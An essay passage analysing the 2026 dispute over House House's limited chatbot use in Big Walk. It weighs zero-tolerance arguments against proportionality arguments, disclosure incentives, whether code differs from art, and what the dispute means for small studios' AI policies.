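|---|---|---|---|---|
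| *Expedition 33* | Made temporary textures | Yes, for up to five days | A player posted the images, and the studio later confirmed AI use | Lost two Indie Game Awards |
| *ARC Raiders* | Spoke many of the characters' lines | Yes | The studio said so | Criticism, some of which the studio called fair |
| *The Roottrees Are Dead* | Made the pictures in the free original | Not in the Steam version, except as a reference for new art | The free version already used them | An illustrator made new pictures |
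| *Spirit Crossing* | Edited configuration files and helped engineers | Still in testing in June 2026 | The co-founder mentioned it on Discord | Online anger and calls for influencers to drop the game |
| *Big Walk* | Answered technical questions and supplied code snippets | Yes, after heavy changes | The studio told the IGF, then the public | Negative reviews, and 19 jurors who will not vote for it |

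The first big protests were about art and voices. Code became a much more common target during 2026, but complaints about art continued. On 10 June, days before the *Spirit Crossing* dispute, Gerblick (2026) reported in *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* that another developer had apologised for AI in a demo and promised no generated assets in the full game. The writer's accusation against Saber Interactive followed in August.

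Two disputes over code are weak evidence of a trend, but organised groups moved in the same direction. Wen notes that the jurors' pledge and the unions' manifesto both went further than most earlier protests. Valve's 2024 disclosure rule already covered code, and the Indie Game Awards' 2025 rule applied to anything "developed using" generative AI. In 2026, players and jurors began to hold particular studios to such standards.

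The order of the disputes may also reflect what outsiders can detect. Anyone can question a strange poster in a screenshot, but players cannot see whether AI wrote a game's code. In both disputes over code, the studio itself revealed that it had used AI. Similar use in 2024 or 2025 might have caused as much anger if developers had talked about it.

Disputes over art are also easier for a studio to end, because it can replace the art. Sandfall replaced its textures, Ludvigsen made new pictures for *The Roottrees Are Dead*, and the developer of *1666 Amsterdam* could promise a final version without AI art. House House could rewrite its ten-line shadow fix, but it could not remove what its programmers had learned from the chatbot.

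## Does a very small amount of AI use matter? The arguments

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that House House used very little AI in *Big Walk*. They disagree about whether the small amount matters, largely because they object to different things. The amount matters little to someone who thinks AI companies stole programmers' work, but a person who is tired of ugly generated art may not care about ten lines of shadow code.

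### The case for a zero threshold

The 19 jurors ruled out any game that used generative AI, and Carolyn Petit of Kotaku wanted developers to use none. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies do serious harm in the way they train their models, run them and push people to adopt them.
2. Anyone who uses a model takes part in that harm, however little they use it.
3. A festival should not honour a game whose makers took part in it.
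4. So no game made with any amount of generative AI should get a vote.

In the statement that Plunkett reprinted, the jurors did not explain why a small use of AI should count as much as a large one. Whether it should count as much depends on the harm, because some harms grow with use and others may not.

Electricity use clearly grows with the number of questions, because a data centre uses power to produce every answer. A studio that asks a thousand questions therefore does more damage than one that asks ten. Training a model takes far more power than answering a question, but the AI company has already used that power before a customer types anything. House House has not said which chatbots it used or how often, so nobody can calculate its share. Still, a five-person team would have difficulty using much electricity by asking about bugs.

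People also lose more paid work as a studio uses more AI. A studio that generates all its character portraits doesn't pay an illustrator to draw them. House House took its shadow problem to a chatbot after its own programmers and a Unity engineer had failed to solve it, so it is hard to identify anyone who lost paid work because of that fix. The studio might have hired a specialist instead, but it has not mentioned considering one.

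An AI company had already trained its model on other programmers' code without their consent when House House asked its question, and the question did not lead the company to take more. Petit called AI use "stolen labor no matter how you cut it". If that is right, a studio that uses a little AI still benefits from the theft. Someone who accepts one slice of a stolen cake also benefits from a theft, though most people would think worse of whoever ate the rest. The lack of consent is a reason to think that House House did something wrong, but not that it did as much wrong as a heavy user.

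A tiny amount of AI use can matter a good deal to normalisation, which depends less on the number of lines than on who uses the tool and who hears about it. An admired studio that mentions using a chatbot for ten lines may do more to make chatbots seem acceptable than an unknown developer who generates a whole game. But *Big Walk* could hardly have made AI seem normal to the public before November, because the public did not know about the game's AI use.

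A limit of zero is also practical because it is easy to remember and leaves no room for use to grow a little each year. When Petit's colleague John Walker said that everyone in the industry uses these tools, Petit replied in Parrish's Kotaku conversation that this was precisely why people needed to be so clear about saying no. Similarly, although the jurors acknowledged that change "does not come at the individual level", they thought independent developers could still push back against something the industry calls inevitable.

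Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, doubts that refusal can achieve much. Cecile, a programmer and environmentalist, accepts most of the jurors' list of harms, including exploited labour, lost skills and enormous power use, but thinks people cannot uninvent AI or "boycott it out of existence". Such efforts, in Cecile's view, might help but will not succeed. The essay dates from June, so it does not comment on the pledge.

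Cecile's objection matters only if the purpose of refusing is to stop the technology. Some people who reject AI call themselves "AI vegans". A vegan may turn down soup made with a spoonful of beef stock without believing that this will save a cow. Similarly, a juror can refuse a vote because of what it would endorse. The zero threshold is reasonable on those terms, but much less convincing as an estimate of how much harm *Big Walk* did.

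### Proportion and the missing limit

Others think the seriousness of AI use depends on how much of it reaches the game, what it replaces and what the developers tried first. On this view, House House deserves much milder treatment than a studio that fills its game with generated art, because it reworked an AI suggestion into ten lines of code after other options had failed. According to Parrish, some jurors also thought that how the studio had used AI should count.

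Santos (2026), in *The Big Walk to the middle-ground*, asked people to criticise studios "proportionately to the mess" and considered the AI in *Clair Obscur* evidently more of a problem than the AI in *Big Walk*. House House provided the facts for a defence based on how little AI it used, but declined to make that defence and wrote that its statement was not an argument for using AI tools at all.

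Nobody in the dispute has said how much AI use still counts as small. Without a stated limit, any studio can describe its own use as small, and most will probably believe it.

A percentage would be a poor limit. If a festival allowed 0.1% of a game's code to be AI-assisted, the developer of a 5,000-line puzzle game could use five such lines, while a studio with a million lines could use a thousand. Neither would have to count the questions it asked an AI for research. A limit on the number of lines would treat the two games alike but encourage developers to squeeze more into each line.

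Some game engines have written limits on AI use, because volunteers and outside programmers often contribute to their code. Godot is a free engine whose source code anyone can read and try to improve. In the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), its maintainers complained that AI had made it easier to submit changes, while the number of qualified reviewers had stayed the same. They also found the reviewing demoralising. Reviewers put up with the tedium partly because they are teaching a newcomer who may one day help run the project, and they don't get that reward when their advice goes to an AI.

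On 1 December, Russell Kay, head of the rival engine GameMaker, announced that GameMaker would adopt Godot's rules. According to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026), it will refuse changes submitted by AI agents, discussion written by AI and "substantial" AI code. The rules do not affect what developers put in their own games.

"Substantial" is a vague word, but a limit on substantial AI use suits the engines' maintainers, who mainly want to save reviewers' time, because a reviewer can check ten lines quickly. The limit doesn't address the concern of an awards juror who objects to the training of the models, since the training was the same whether a programmer takes ten lines from a model or ten thousand. People have to agree on which harm they want to limit before they can choose a sensible threshold.

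Cases still differ in degree, even without a precise limit. Nobody can name the exact number of borrowed sentences that turns an essay into plagiarism, but a teacher can distinguish one clumsy paraphrase from a copied chapter. *Big Walk* is near the bottom of any plausible scale of AI use. A juror voting on one game can reasonably rely on that kind of judgement. A festival with hundreds of entrants has a greater need for a written limit, because developers must decide for themselves whether to enter.

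### Is code different from art?

Many people who would object to an AI-generated painting accept AI-generated code. They argue that players want to encounter another person's expression in a picture or a song, but do not experience code that way. They also point out that programmers have reused one another's code for decades. If both points are right, the usual objections to AI art do not apply to House House's shadow fix.

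Lee (2026), in *Reasons to dislike AI coding*, makes a version of the first point. People who want software generally pay for what it does, and Lee argues that this holds "regardless of how the artefact is made". A player whose game runs smoothly at sunset benefits equally whether the idea came from a chatbot or a colleague. Lee thinks that anyone who treats software as art has to assume, without further argument, that only people should make it.

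Santos thought most people would object if a studio had used AI for 0.1% of its concept art, writing or voice acting, but that code is in a "nebulous area". Some programmers told Santos that all code is art, while others reserved the word for special cases such as the demoscene, a subculture whose members write programs to show off their skill with pictures and sound.

The jurors had already answered this in their statement, which calls programming a creative discipline. A month earlier, Lefkowitz (2026) had defended the same idea at length in *Programming Isn't Special*. Lefkowitz, a programmer, thinks people wrongly imagine that art must be lofty and useless. One example, borrowed from the critic John Berger, is a group portrait that an art historian described in ecstatic terms. An old painter needed work, and some officials, who probably wanted a portrait, paid for one. The portrait was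 art even though it was a commissioned job with an ordinary purpose.

Lefkowitz is best known for inventing Deferred, a way of organising code for tasks that finish later. The existing method worked, but Lefkowitz found it ugly and tedious. Other programmers built on the idea, and it influenced a standard feature of JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Lefkowitz also admits that most code is nothing like Deferred and compares it to copywriting. That comparison probably also applies to ten lines that stop a distant gum tree from casting a shadow.

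Lefkowitz's argument does show that if the line between code and art is meant to reflect what players experience, it is in the wrong place. Code makes *Big Walk*'s voice chat fade as friends walk away from each other, and that effect is among the most expressive things in the game. The shadow fix differs from it in what it does, though both are code. A festival that exempted all programming would also exempt AI-written code for the parts of a game that players remember best.

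The jurors' objection does not require code to be art, either, because they wrote about the *labour* of programming and the use of past work without its creators' consent. In *spirit crossings ai problem*, the blog post attacking Spry Fox's use of Claude, curiousquail likewise asked whether code was not also art, "Or intellectual property?" A plumber has a right to be paid for ordinary pipes, and if a company took programmers' work without permission, it is not excused because the work was dull.

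This also weakens the argument from reuse. Programmers constantly copy from one another, but often under licences in which the original authors set conditions, such as keeping their names attached. People who answer questions on forums also expect others to use their answers. A chatbot's reply usually comes without a name or a licence, so a programmer cannot tell whose conditions to follow.

Even programmers who use AI worry that it may copy other people's code. Castle Game Engine, an open-source engine for games written in Pascal, has a policy on AI contributions. Its author, Michalis, thinks that letting AI complete a single line probably infringes nobody's rights, because the suggestion mostly follows the programmer's own code just above it. But he considers it almost certain that generating a complete version of a well-known algorithm violates the original author's licence. House House's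 ten lines fall between those examples. The studio rewrote them extensively for an unusual problem, which makes close copying less likely, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot check.

The difference between code and art helps explain why players mind AI code less than AI art, but it doesn't resolve the objection of programmers whose code was used to train the model without their consent.

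### The silence and the price of disclosure

Some critics mainly fault House House for not disclosing its use of AI. They argue that buyers are entitled to decide whether to pay for a game made with AI, and that they can't do so if the seller doesn't tell them. These critics say House House knew for at least three months and told no customers. On this argument, the studio wronged its customers even if its use of AI was harmless.

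Parrish thought the lack of choice was worse than the AI use. Santos said the studio was indisputably wrong to wait until it was "effectively forced" to speak. Ashley Schofield of the games site Rock Paper Shotgun, whose article Santos summarised, suspected that House House was trying to keep the public's goodwill after supporting the Palestinian-led boycott. The studio had announced its decision about Xbox only 26 days before the disclosure.

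The streamer Nick Reineke had a more concrete complaint. Reineke has a policy of not covering games that use AI, and had unknowingly broken it by streaming *Big Walk*. In a post that Jay reproduced, Reineke accused House House of "knowingly lying about AI disclosure" and withholding the truth for months. Other streamers with similar policies publicly regretted featuring the game. They were harmed because they had promoted it to their audiences in the mistaken belief that it was made without AI.

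"Lying" is too strong a word, though. Reineke's post did not identify a false statement by the studio, and House House had fair reason to think Steam did not want the information. Schofield's suspicion about the studio's motive is also doubtful, because a studio determined to protect its image would have been foolish to describe its AI use to a festival with hundreds of judges. Jay reports that the narrative designer Bruno Diaz noted the irony that judges knew about the chatbot only because House House had followed the festival's disclosure guidelines.

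Cook, the judge who wrote for Possibility Space, thought that only a significant leak from inside the studio would otherwise have revealed it. This creates an unpleasant incentive. Suppose disclosing AI use costs a studio an amount L, being caught hiding it costs a larger amount M, and the chance of being caught is p. A studio that cares only about its own losses will hide the use whenever

p × M < L

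If getting caught does a developer five times as much harm as disclosing, the developer is better off hiding AI use unless the chance of discovery is at least 20%. For a few reworked lines of code, the chance may be closer to 2%, and getting caught would then have to do 50 times as much harm. These figures are invented, but the main difficulty is the low chance of discovery. Cook's proposal for a written festival rule would make getting caught more harmful but no more likely.

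Many developers are not so calculating. A large number of entrants declared their AI use to the festival this year when they could have left it out, but they did so before seeing what happened to House House. Santos predicted that the extreme reactions would lead more studios to hide their AI use rather than reduce it. Cliff Bleszinski, the lead designer of the original *Gears of War* games, thought this had already happened, writing in a post quoted by GamesRadar+ that "no one can/wants to admit it now".

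The incentive helps explain why a studio would stay silent, but the buyers' complaint still stands because they had no chance to choose. It is also unclear how much of the punishment was for disclosing AI use and how much was for disclosing it late. *Slotbound*'s developer openly described heavy AI use months before release and still sold many copies. If House House had posted the same statement in August, its critics would have had one less reason to be angry, though the 19 jurors would presumably have voted the same way.

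House House's worry that voluntary disclosures might help to normalise AI is plausible. If many respected studios say they used a chatbot only a little, other developers may conclude that light use is respectable. A studio that wants to resist AI then seems to have to choose between informing buyers and avoiding publicity for the tools.

Santos treated this worry as the studio's excuse for its silence and thought it put House House "even further in the wrong". That reading is unfair, because the studio gave Steam's rules as its reason for not disclosing earlier, and mentioned normalisation in the same statement in which it disclosed the AI use. The studio might have had the concern for some time, but it did not use it to justify its silence.

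The risk of normalising AI use is a weak reason not to disclose it. Developers talk to each other, so AI use can become ordinary inside the industry without customers hearing about it. Customers and jurors can object only to uses they know about. House House also apologised in its disclosure, and the following week's news is unlikely to have encouraged other studios to use AI.

### Was the reaction out of proportion?

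People who thought the reaction excessive had different reasons. Bleszinski told the critics to "get over themselves" and argued that people should accept AI because so many developers use it. Jay called the reaction "deranged" and House House's statement "grovelling", and thought that people who demand purity were making a progressive studio suffer. John Walker opposed AI as firmly as many of the critics did, but thought they had picked a bad target.

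Bleszinski's argument is the weakest of these, because a practice can be common and still be wrong. Petit made this point to John Walker, who agreed. Walker had only been trying to explain how programmers come to use a tool they might otherwise oppose. Everyone around them runs code through it, he said, so they easily forget that it is the same technology that powers "plagiarism art and military drones".

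John Walker bases his case on his belief that nearly all the year's best games used LLMs and that *Big Walk* used them about the least. If he is right, the public was punishing *Big Walk* while praising games that used LLMs more. He accused some people of trying to win "an internet battle of virtue" by out-hating everyone else.

He gave no figures for this year's games, and few are available. Santos cites a Vivrato survey in which 94% of 101 senior studio leaders reported using AI in at least one of nine stages of production. This supports the belief that AI is widespread, but a single use in one stage was enough to count, so the survey cannot show that any particular game used more AI than *Big Walk*. John Walker is still probably right, since a studio that used any AI would find it difficult to use much less than *Big Walk* did.

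Even if he is right, Petit does not have to change her mind about *Big Walk*. She can say that the other games should lose their honours too, and regret only that their makers have not owned up. She also hesitated to condemn the studio as harshly as some people online had, answering "Maybe not" to her own question of whether House House should be "crucified in the court of public opinion". She still did not want the game to win at the festival, which is consistent because losing a prize is a much milder penalty than public disgrace.

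Cook rejected the phrase "public flogging" and thought the argument was normal for a creative community. According to Santos, Cook also thought precedent favored disqualifying *Big Walk*. It is an odd precedent to rely on because the festival, unlike the Indie Game Awards, had no rule against AI.

Whether the reaction was measured also depends on whether people mean individual responses or their combined effect. Jay grouped hostile reviews, refund demands and angry streamers together, but most of the people involved did something quite minor, such as posting a negative review, asking for a refund or deciding how to vote as a juror. None of them chose the total, which fell on five people in Melbourne within a couple of days. Critics can truthfully say that their own response was measured, while House House can still find the combined reaction overwhelming. Reineke's accusation of lying is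 harder to defend as measured, because it went beyond what the studio had done.

### Six borderline cases

Taken literally, a refusal to accept generative AI "in any capacity" covers much more than copied code. The table applies that wording to six situations programmers could easily encounter. Two of them, the explained error and the forum post, come from Popular AI.

| Situation | Does the strict rule forbid it? | What evidence might exist? |
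|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains an error, and the programmer writes the fix alone | Yes | The programmer's chat history |
| An AI answer appears above ordinary search results | Yes, if the programmer uses it | Possibly a search history, but not what the programmer read |
| An AI autocomplete tool finishes a line of code | Yes | Settings or usage records on the programmer's computer |
| A programmer follows a forum post that someone else wrote with AI | Unclear | The poster's word |
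| The engine or a plug-in contains AI-assisted code | Unclear | Public records of contributions, if the contributors were candid |
| A programmer reads an AI suggestion and discards it | Yes | The programmer's chat history |

Some of these uses have become ordinary, as Castle Game Engine's policy shows. Michalis recommends asking AI to explain code and find bugs, provided the programmer checks the answer. He also approves of AI autocomplete when the programmer can see at once that the suggestion is exactly what they wanted to type. He advises rejecting suggestions that make no sense, without searching them for "nuggets of truth". Contributors may submit AI-written code, but they must understand every line and take responsibility for it.

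House House would probably pass that test, since its programmers understood the shadow problem and extensively reworked the suggestion. But Michalis wrote the policy to keep bad code out of an engine, and says that it mostly leaves aside how companies trained their models. So the jurors could accept everything in it about good programming and still refuse to vote for games with AI-assisted code.

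Asking a chatbot to explain an error adds no lines of code, so it is the hardest case for anyone who measures AI use by its share of the code. A strict rule at least treats it consistently, counting it as AI use because the programmer deliberately used AI and benefited from it. House House mainly used chatbots in this way, so a rule that exempted explanations would excuse most of the studio's AI use while still covering the snippets.

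A strict rule against AI forbids asking a model for a suggestion even if the programmer discards it and the game gains nothing, because the programmer has still used the model and a little electricity. The website nogenaigames, which lists games that use generative AI, is similarly strict. If a game's developers used AI "at any point", the site will not remove the game from its list, though it may add a comment. A developer who tries a chatbot once, dislikes it and never uses it again therefore gets the same listing as an enthusiast, which gives people who have already experimented with AI little reason to stop.

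Autocomplete is a hard case because programmers used it long before LLMs. Older tools suggest names that already exist in the program, such as a function the programmer defined earlier. Newer ones also use a model to predict what comes next. Both kinds of suggestion can appear in the same menu, and Michalis describes AI suggestions as an addition to the older kind. A programmer may not know which kind completed a particular line, and nobody can tell from the finished game.

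People may read the AI answer above search results without wanting it. A programmer who searches for an error message sees a generated explanation before the links, and may have read the useful sentence before scrolling past. Software makers also turn on AI features in other programs. Hit Point Press' *Do you use generative AI in your work?* describes the tabletop games publisher as staunchly opposed to AI and says it has never used any in its creative process. The page also says that programs have sometimes had AI features enabled by default without the company's consent or knowledge. If a publisher that actively avoids AI can't always keep it out, a small game studio can't promise much more.

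A programmer may use AI output from a forum post without any sign that AI was involved. Someone asks a chatbot a question, tidies up the reply and posts it under their own name. A developer who finds the post a year later sees only helpful advice from a stranger. If they use it in the game, they break a rule about what the game contains, but not a rule about what the developer did.

AI-assisted code in an engine raises the same question on a much larger scale. Castle Game Engine accepts such code, so a developer could use it to make a game, avoid chatbots, and still ship lines that a model helped to write. Godot and GameMaker refuse only substantial AI code, so they may also contain small amounts. If jurors applied the strict wording to everything inside a game, they might have to reject a large share of the entries. Considering only the entrant's own work would avoid this, but a studio could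 then buy a plug-in full of AI-written code instead of generating it.

This is also the only one of the six cases that an outsider can sometimes check. Open-source projects keep public records of who proposed each change, and a contributor may have mentioned using AI there. Those records are reliable only if the contributor was honest, and a company that keeps its source code private may publish none. For the explained error, the autocomplete and the discarded suggestion, the evidence is usually on the developer's computer or account. For the search answer and the forum post, even the developer may not know what happened.

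Jurors could make the rule fairer by applying it only to AI that a developer knowingly chose to use. They would still reject *Big Walk*, along with any game whose developer had AI explain an error, used AI autocomplete or asked AI for a suggestion and then discarded it. They would accept a game whose developer trusted a stranger's forum post or used an engine with a few AI-assisted lines in it. This rule would be easier for developers to follow but no easier to enforce, because jurors would have to establish what a developer knew as well as what they did.

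## What the dispute means for small studios

A small studio has more reason than a large one to ask a chatbot for help, and more to lose if its audience objects. House House had five people when it needed an expert on how Unity's graphics code decides which shadows to draw. A big publisher may employ programmers who work on little else. A small team can spend weeks learning the subject, pay a specialist, release the game with the fault, or ask a chatbot, which costs next to nothing. Because the team builds on another company's engine, it will probably face the same choice on its next project.

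Small studios can rarely afford much advertising, so they depend on reviews, streamers, prizes and goodwill. In November, some of the people who provide that support objected to the AI-assisted code in Big Walk. House House had already sold a million copies by then, but a team whose game had sold 3,000 might not have been able to afford to start another after a week of similar objections.

### The case for using AI

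Osama Dorias, who signed the jurors' pledge, said in Wen's article that independent developers worry about being left behind if they ignore AI completely. An anonymous developer in the same article said they used to spend 80% of their time working out how to build a feature. With AI coding tools, they can now think about why the game needs it and how it fits with everything else. The developer thinks these tools have made a difference comparable to that of free commercial engines.

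The developer had worked at a large studio, where specialists handled the programming. Getting a feature made there meant writing a specification, convincing engineers and producers, and waiting weeks. Now the developer can go from an idea to a result "in an afternoon". For somebody working alone, that matters much more than typing code faster. *Slotbound*, whose solo developer had almost no experience, suggests that games made this way can sell.

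But this developer has also lost something useful by no longer having to convince engineers. An engineer may point out that a feature will ruin the frame rate or take a month to test, while a chatbot may simply write it. The developer does not want fully automated production, but this is still a much heavier use of AI than House House described. House House knew what it wanted the shadows to do and had programmers who could rewrite a poor suggestion.

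### The case against

European game workers' unions published their manifesto, *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, on 16 November, a week after the jurors' pledge. Members of IWGB Game Workers, the British union branch, wrote it with Irish, Spanish and Italian groups. Parker (2026), in *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers*, also lists French and German unions among those behind it. Delegates from all six met in Manchester on the day it was published.

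The unions' manifesto is mostly about what employers do with AI. The unions complain that some companies force workers to use it, while others call it optional but expect a pace nobody could keep up without it. Workers then spend their days supervising a model and fixing its mistakes. According to 松本 (2026), in *生成AI”関連の共同マニフェストを欧州のゲーム労組などが公開*, the unions also object that employers can blame workers for errors in output they were told to use.

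Much of this applies poorly to a five-person studio, where the people who choose a tool are usually the people who use it. Parker reports that the unions want workers to decide "when, where and how to use" generative AI, while considering the environment, the law, honesty and other concerns. House House could plausibly say that its workers did decide. But the unions also ask players to "be vocal about disliking genAI in games", and players can't easily tell whether a manager imposed a chatbot or a programmer chose to use it.

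Other parts of the manifesto do apply to small teams. The unions say that employers disproportionately give AI the work juniors used to do, and that this leaves fewer ways into the industry. A two-person studio that could have hired its first junior programmer may buy an AI subscription instead, so someone misses out on a job even though nobody is laid off.

IWGB Game Workers also cite research by Shaw and Nave (2026), whose participants often accepted wrong answers from AI, especially under time pressure. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A small studio close to release is short of time and often has nobody else who can check the answer. House House's programmers rejected several useless replies, but they had already studied the problem and could measure whether the game ran faster. A team asking about a subject it doesn't understand, such as network security, would find it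 much harder to spot a bad answer.

The unions also claim that work with generative AI is "less desirable, fulfilling, and educational" than the same work without it. Wen's anonymous developer finds it more fulfilling. Whether it is less educational probably depends on how the programmer uses the answer. Someone who reads an explanation and writes the fix may learn much more than someone who pastes in a file and moves on.

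Many developers refuse to use AI for reasons of taste. *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI* (Wood, 2026) gathers the views of more than 30 people, with credits on games including *Dispatch*, *Marvel Rivals* and *Dragon Age*. In *Gamers don't want it* (Wood, 2026), Pocketpair, the company behind the hit survival game *Palworld*, says it avoids AI because players hate it and because its artists "like doing stuff themselves". The first reason is a commercial judgement that could change if players' attitudes did, but the artists' preference would still hold even if nobody outside the company cared.

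Smaller developers were at least as firm at the Game Developers Conference earlier in the year. Adam Saltsman of Finji said the company would "absolutely not" use generative AI in its games, and Abby Howard of Black Tabby Games, which made *Slay the Princess*, thought it made a game feel cheap. Both views appear in *Gdc 2026 ai game developer conference*, a news feature reposted by techyes.pages.dev. Scott Goffman of Panic Ensues Software had tried AI-generated 3D models as a starting point but found that repairing them would take longer than making the objects from scratch, according to Gamepressure's *Generative AI is overhyped nonsense and we don’t need it*.

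Howard and Goffman's complaints were about things a player sees. They are good reasons for a small studio to keep generated pictures out of its game, but they don't apply to a ten-line change to shadow culling, which has no style that could look shoddy. An objection to using AI for that change would have to rest on one of the other arguments, about training data, jobs, or what the studio would be endorsing.

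### What the industry survey found

GDC's organisers published *State of the Game Industry* (2026) on 12 November, three days after the pledge, so respondents answered before they could have read about *Big Walk*. In *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*, Takahashi (2026) reports more than 2,600 respondents from 69 countries. 林 (2026), in *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI*, reports over 2,300. That may be the previous edition's total, since Takahashi reports that the number of respondents grew by 12%, and a 12% increase on 2,300 is about 2,580.

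Forty per cent of respondents said they used generative AI at work, up four percentage points from the previous edition of the survey. Fifty-five per cent thought it was having a negative effect on the industry, up one point. Use varied a good deal between groups.

| Group | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 40% |
| Studios that make only mobile games | 70% |
| Teams making free-to-play games | 58% |
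| Developers over 45 | 54% |
| Men | 45% |
| Women | 33% |

News reports of the survey did not give a share for independent studios, which would be the most useful figure here, but they did report how much pressure people felt. *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場* (林, 2026) reports that 27% of people at "AAA" (biggest-budget) studios felt encouraged or pressed to use generative AI, compared with 9% at independents. That supports the view that the unions' complaint about compulsion mainly concerns large companies. Independent developers may still feel pushed by rivals or a lack of money, which a question about encouragement at work might not pick up.

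Lane's *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (2026) calls the respondents developers, but they also included marketers, executives and investors. They used AI for research, prototypes, text and presentations as well as code. The 40% therefore includes a marketer who uses a chatbot to edit a slide as well as a programmer who uses one to write a combat system. IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026) reported that 57% of those who used AI did so daily, which works out to about 23% of everyone surveyed.

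Earlier in the dispute, people quoted a survey in which 94% of studio leaders reported some AI use. The two results are compatible, because a studio of 200 people counts as using AI if one of them uses a chatbot. Most studios may therefore have some AI use even though most of the people in them don't use it, which matters to a juror or player trying to guess how common AI is.

Respondents generally saw value in AI for repetitive tasks, research and prototypes, but opposed it for creative work or anything shown directly to players. House House used it mainly for research, one of the less controversial uses within its profession. Still, many of the same respondents worried that relying on AI would stop young developers from learning essential skills.

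### Faster coding and finished games

If AI lets a small team finish sooner, the fear of being left behind is reasonable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%, but downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

One likely reason for the difference is that coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes up a share c of a project and AI makes it s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then needs this fraction of its original time:

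1 − c + c/s

An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much, so the table uses 2.8 for s. The shares are invented.

| Coding as a share of the work | Time needed | Projects finished in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 1.15 times as many |
| 36% | 77% | 1.30 times as many |
| 50% | 68% | 1.47 times as many |
| 80% | 49% | 2.06 times as many |

If coding made up 36% of the work on a project, a 180% gain in coding would produce the 30% rise in releases. This does not mean that the programmers in the study spent 36% of their time coding, because the 180% figure is the top of a range and extra coding activity can include code that nobody needed or that somebody had to fix later. But the calculation shows how a large gain in one task can become a modest gain overall.

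Only games with simple graphics and one developer are likely to be near the top of the table. Somebody also has to do the art, sound, writing and testing, and a chatbot that speeds up programming doesn't fix a puzzle that players find boring. On *Big Walk*, faster coding would not have reduced the work of modelling the plants or recording the kookaburras.

The number of new games on Steam rose by 144% in the year to November 2026, far more than the 30% in the study. But that growth includes newcomers who might not have made a game without AI, so it doesn't measure how much faster existing studios became. The study's result for downloads has a parallel on Steam, where AI disclosures are much more common among games with hardly any reviews than among popular ones. About 175 games came out on Steam each day in November. A studio that finishes early still has to get noticed among them, and losing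 the goodwill of critics and streamers makes that harder.

Saving time can keep a studio in business even if its game sells no better. For example, suppose a five-person team costs $30,000 a month and expects to work for two years. If coding is 20% of the work and the gain is as large as in the table, the team finishes about three months early and saves roughly $93,000. If the team is about to run out of money, those savings might make the difference between releasing the game and not releasing it.

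These averages don't measure the kind of help the chatbot gave House House. The studio says its programmers and a Unity engineer had already failed to find a fix, so without the chatbot the game might have shipped with a slower sunset rather than at a later date. Such help is hard to quantify, but for a team without a graphics specialist it may be more valuable than writing code faster.

### Seals and lists

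Some studios now advertise that they don't use AI. Polygon Treehouse, a small developer, created a "No Gen AI" seal that others can display with their games. Its co-founder Alex Kanaris-Sotiriou told Wen that developers "of all shapes and sizes" are very concerned about the issue. Polygon Treehouse has not kept track of how many developers use the seal, so it is unlikely to be auditing them, and buyers have to trust the studio that displays it.

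The news site Aftermath began its list *All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI* (Grayson, 2026) in July 2026 and updated it on 13 November. Grayson invites studios to get in touch and quotes their reasons. À La Mode Games, which inherited one of the prizes that *Expedition 33* lost, wrote that it enjoys making things and finds it "literally easier" not to use AI. Achtung Autobahn wrote only "AI sucks." Aetheric Games argued that users cannot check whether a model's makers obtained their training data ethically or legally, and so should assume that they did not.

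Grayson openly despises the technology and wants to promote studios that refuse it, and he describes no way of checking what they tell him. The list still has some value, because a named studio's public promise gives former employees and rivals something specific to contradict. The site Higher Plain Games has kept a similar list, *Devs without Gen-AI* (2026), since October.

A promise does not protect a studio from false accusations either. Abandoned Sheep, which is on Aftermath's list, said people had claimed that the main promotional picture for *Schrodinger's Cat Burglar* was AI-generated. An artist had made it by hand in 2022, before AI pictures of that quality existed. The studio commissioned another picture from the same artist, and people said that one was AI-generated too. Saved sketches and layered files can help an illustrator answer such accusations. A programmer's change history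 shows when somebody added a line of code, but not where the idea came from.

David Ventura, who runs the studio Ichigoichie, thinks developers have a duty to take clear public positions on AI because it is spreading faster than laws or careful thought about it. That makes sense for a studio that is sure of its position, but if an unsure studio adopts a no-AI seal, even a small lapse can break a promise to players. Players were angry at House House over *Big Walk* even though the studio had never made such a promise about the game.

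### The game jam that lost its partner

Refusing AI is more complicated when it extends to suppliers. The International Game Developers Association's special interest group for game writers had planned a game jam, a short event where people make games to a deadline. Its partner was Arcweave, which makes a tool for writing branching stories. The 2025 jam had gone well, producing more than 100 games, and over 200 people had signed up for the next one.

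Members then complained that Arcweave's tool included generative AI features. On 13 November the IGDA Game Writing SIG withdrew, explaining in *An Update Regarding the 2026 Arcjam* (2026) that it did not want to appear to endorse AI for game stories. It admitted that it had assumed nothing had changed in a year and had not checked its partner properly. It offered to run the jam alone, but Arcweave declined because that would have changed how people submitted games so close to the event, and took over the jam instead.

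The writers' group will no longer work with any tool that has "any level" of generative AI features, even if its writers never use them. This is easier to check than most rules in the dispute, because companies advertise their features. But a small studio would struggle to apply the same rule to everything it uses. A preview of Unreal Engine 5.9, released in November, includes a tool that generates images and ideas for 3D objects from a scene in progress, according to a headline accompanying 松本's article. The writers' group can hold its next jam without a partner, but a studio three years into an Unreal game can't switch engines just to avoid an AI feature in the new version.

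### What a studio policy would have to decide

By early December, less than four weeks after House House promised a fuller AI policy, there was no public sign of one. The policy will need careful wording, because a sentence such as "we don't use generative AI" leaves most of the difficult decisions to whichever developer is fixing a bug.

The studio mainly used chatbots for research, so that is a natural place for a small studio's rules on AI to start. A rule that programmers may ask chatbots questions but never paste the answers is easy to remember and would have kept copied snippets out of *Big Walk*, but it would not have won back the 19 jurors, who object to any use of AI. A studio that wants their votes has to forbid the questions too, and should say what a stuck programmer may do instead, perhaps pay a consultant for a day or drop the feature.

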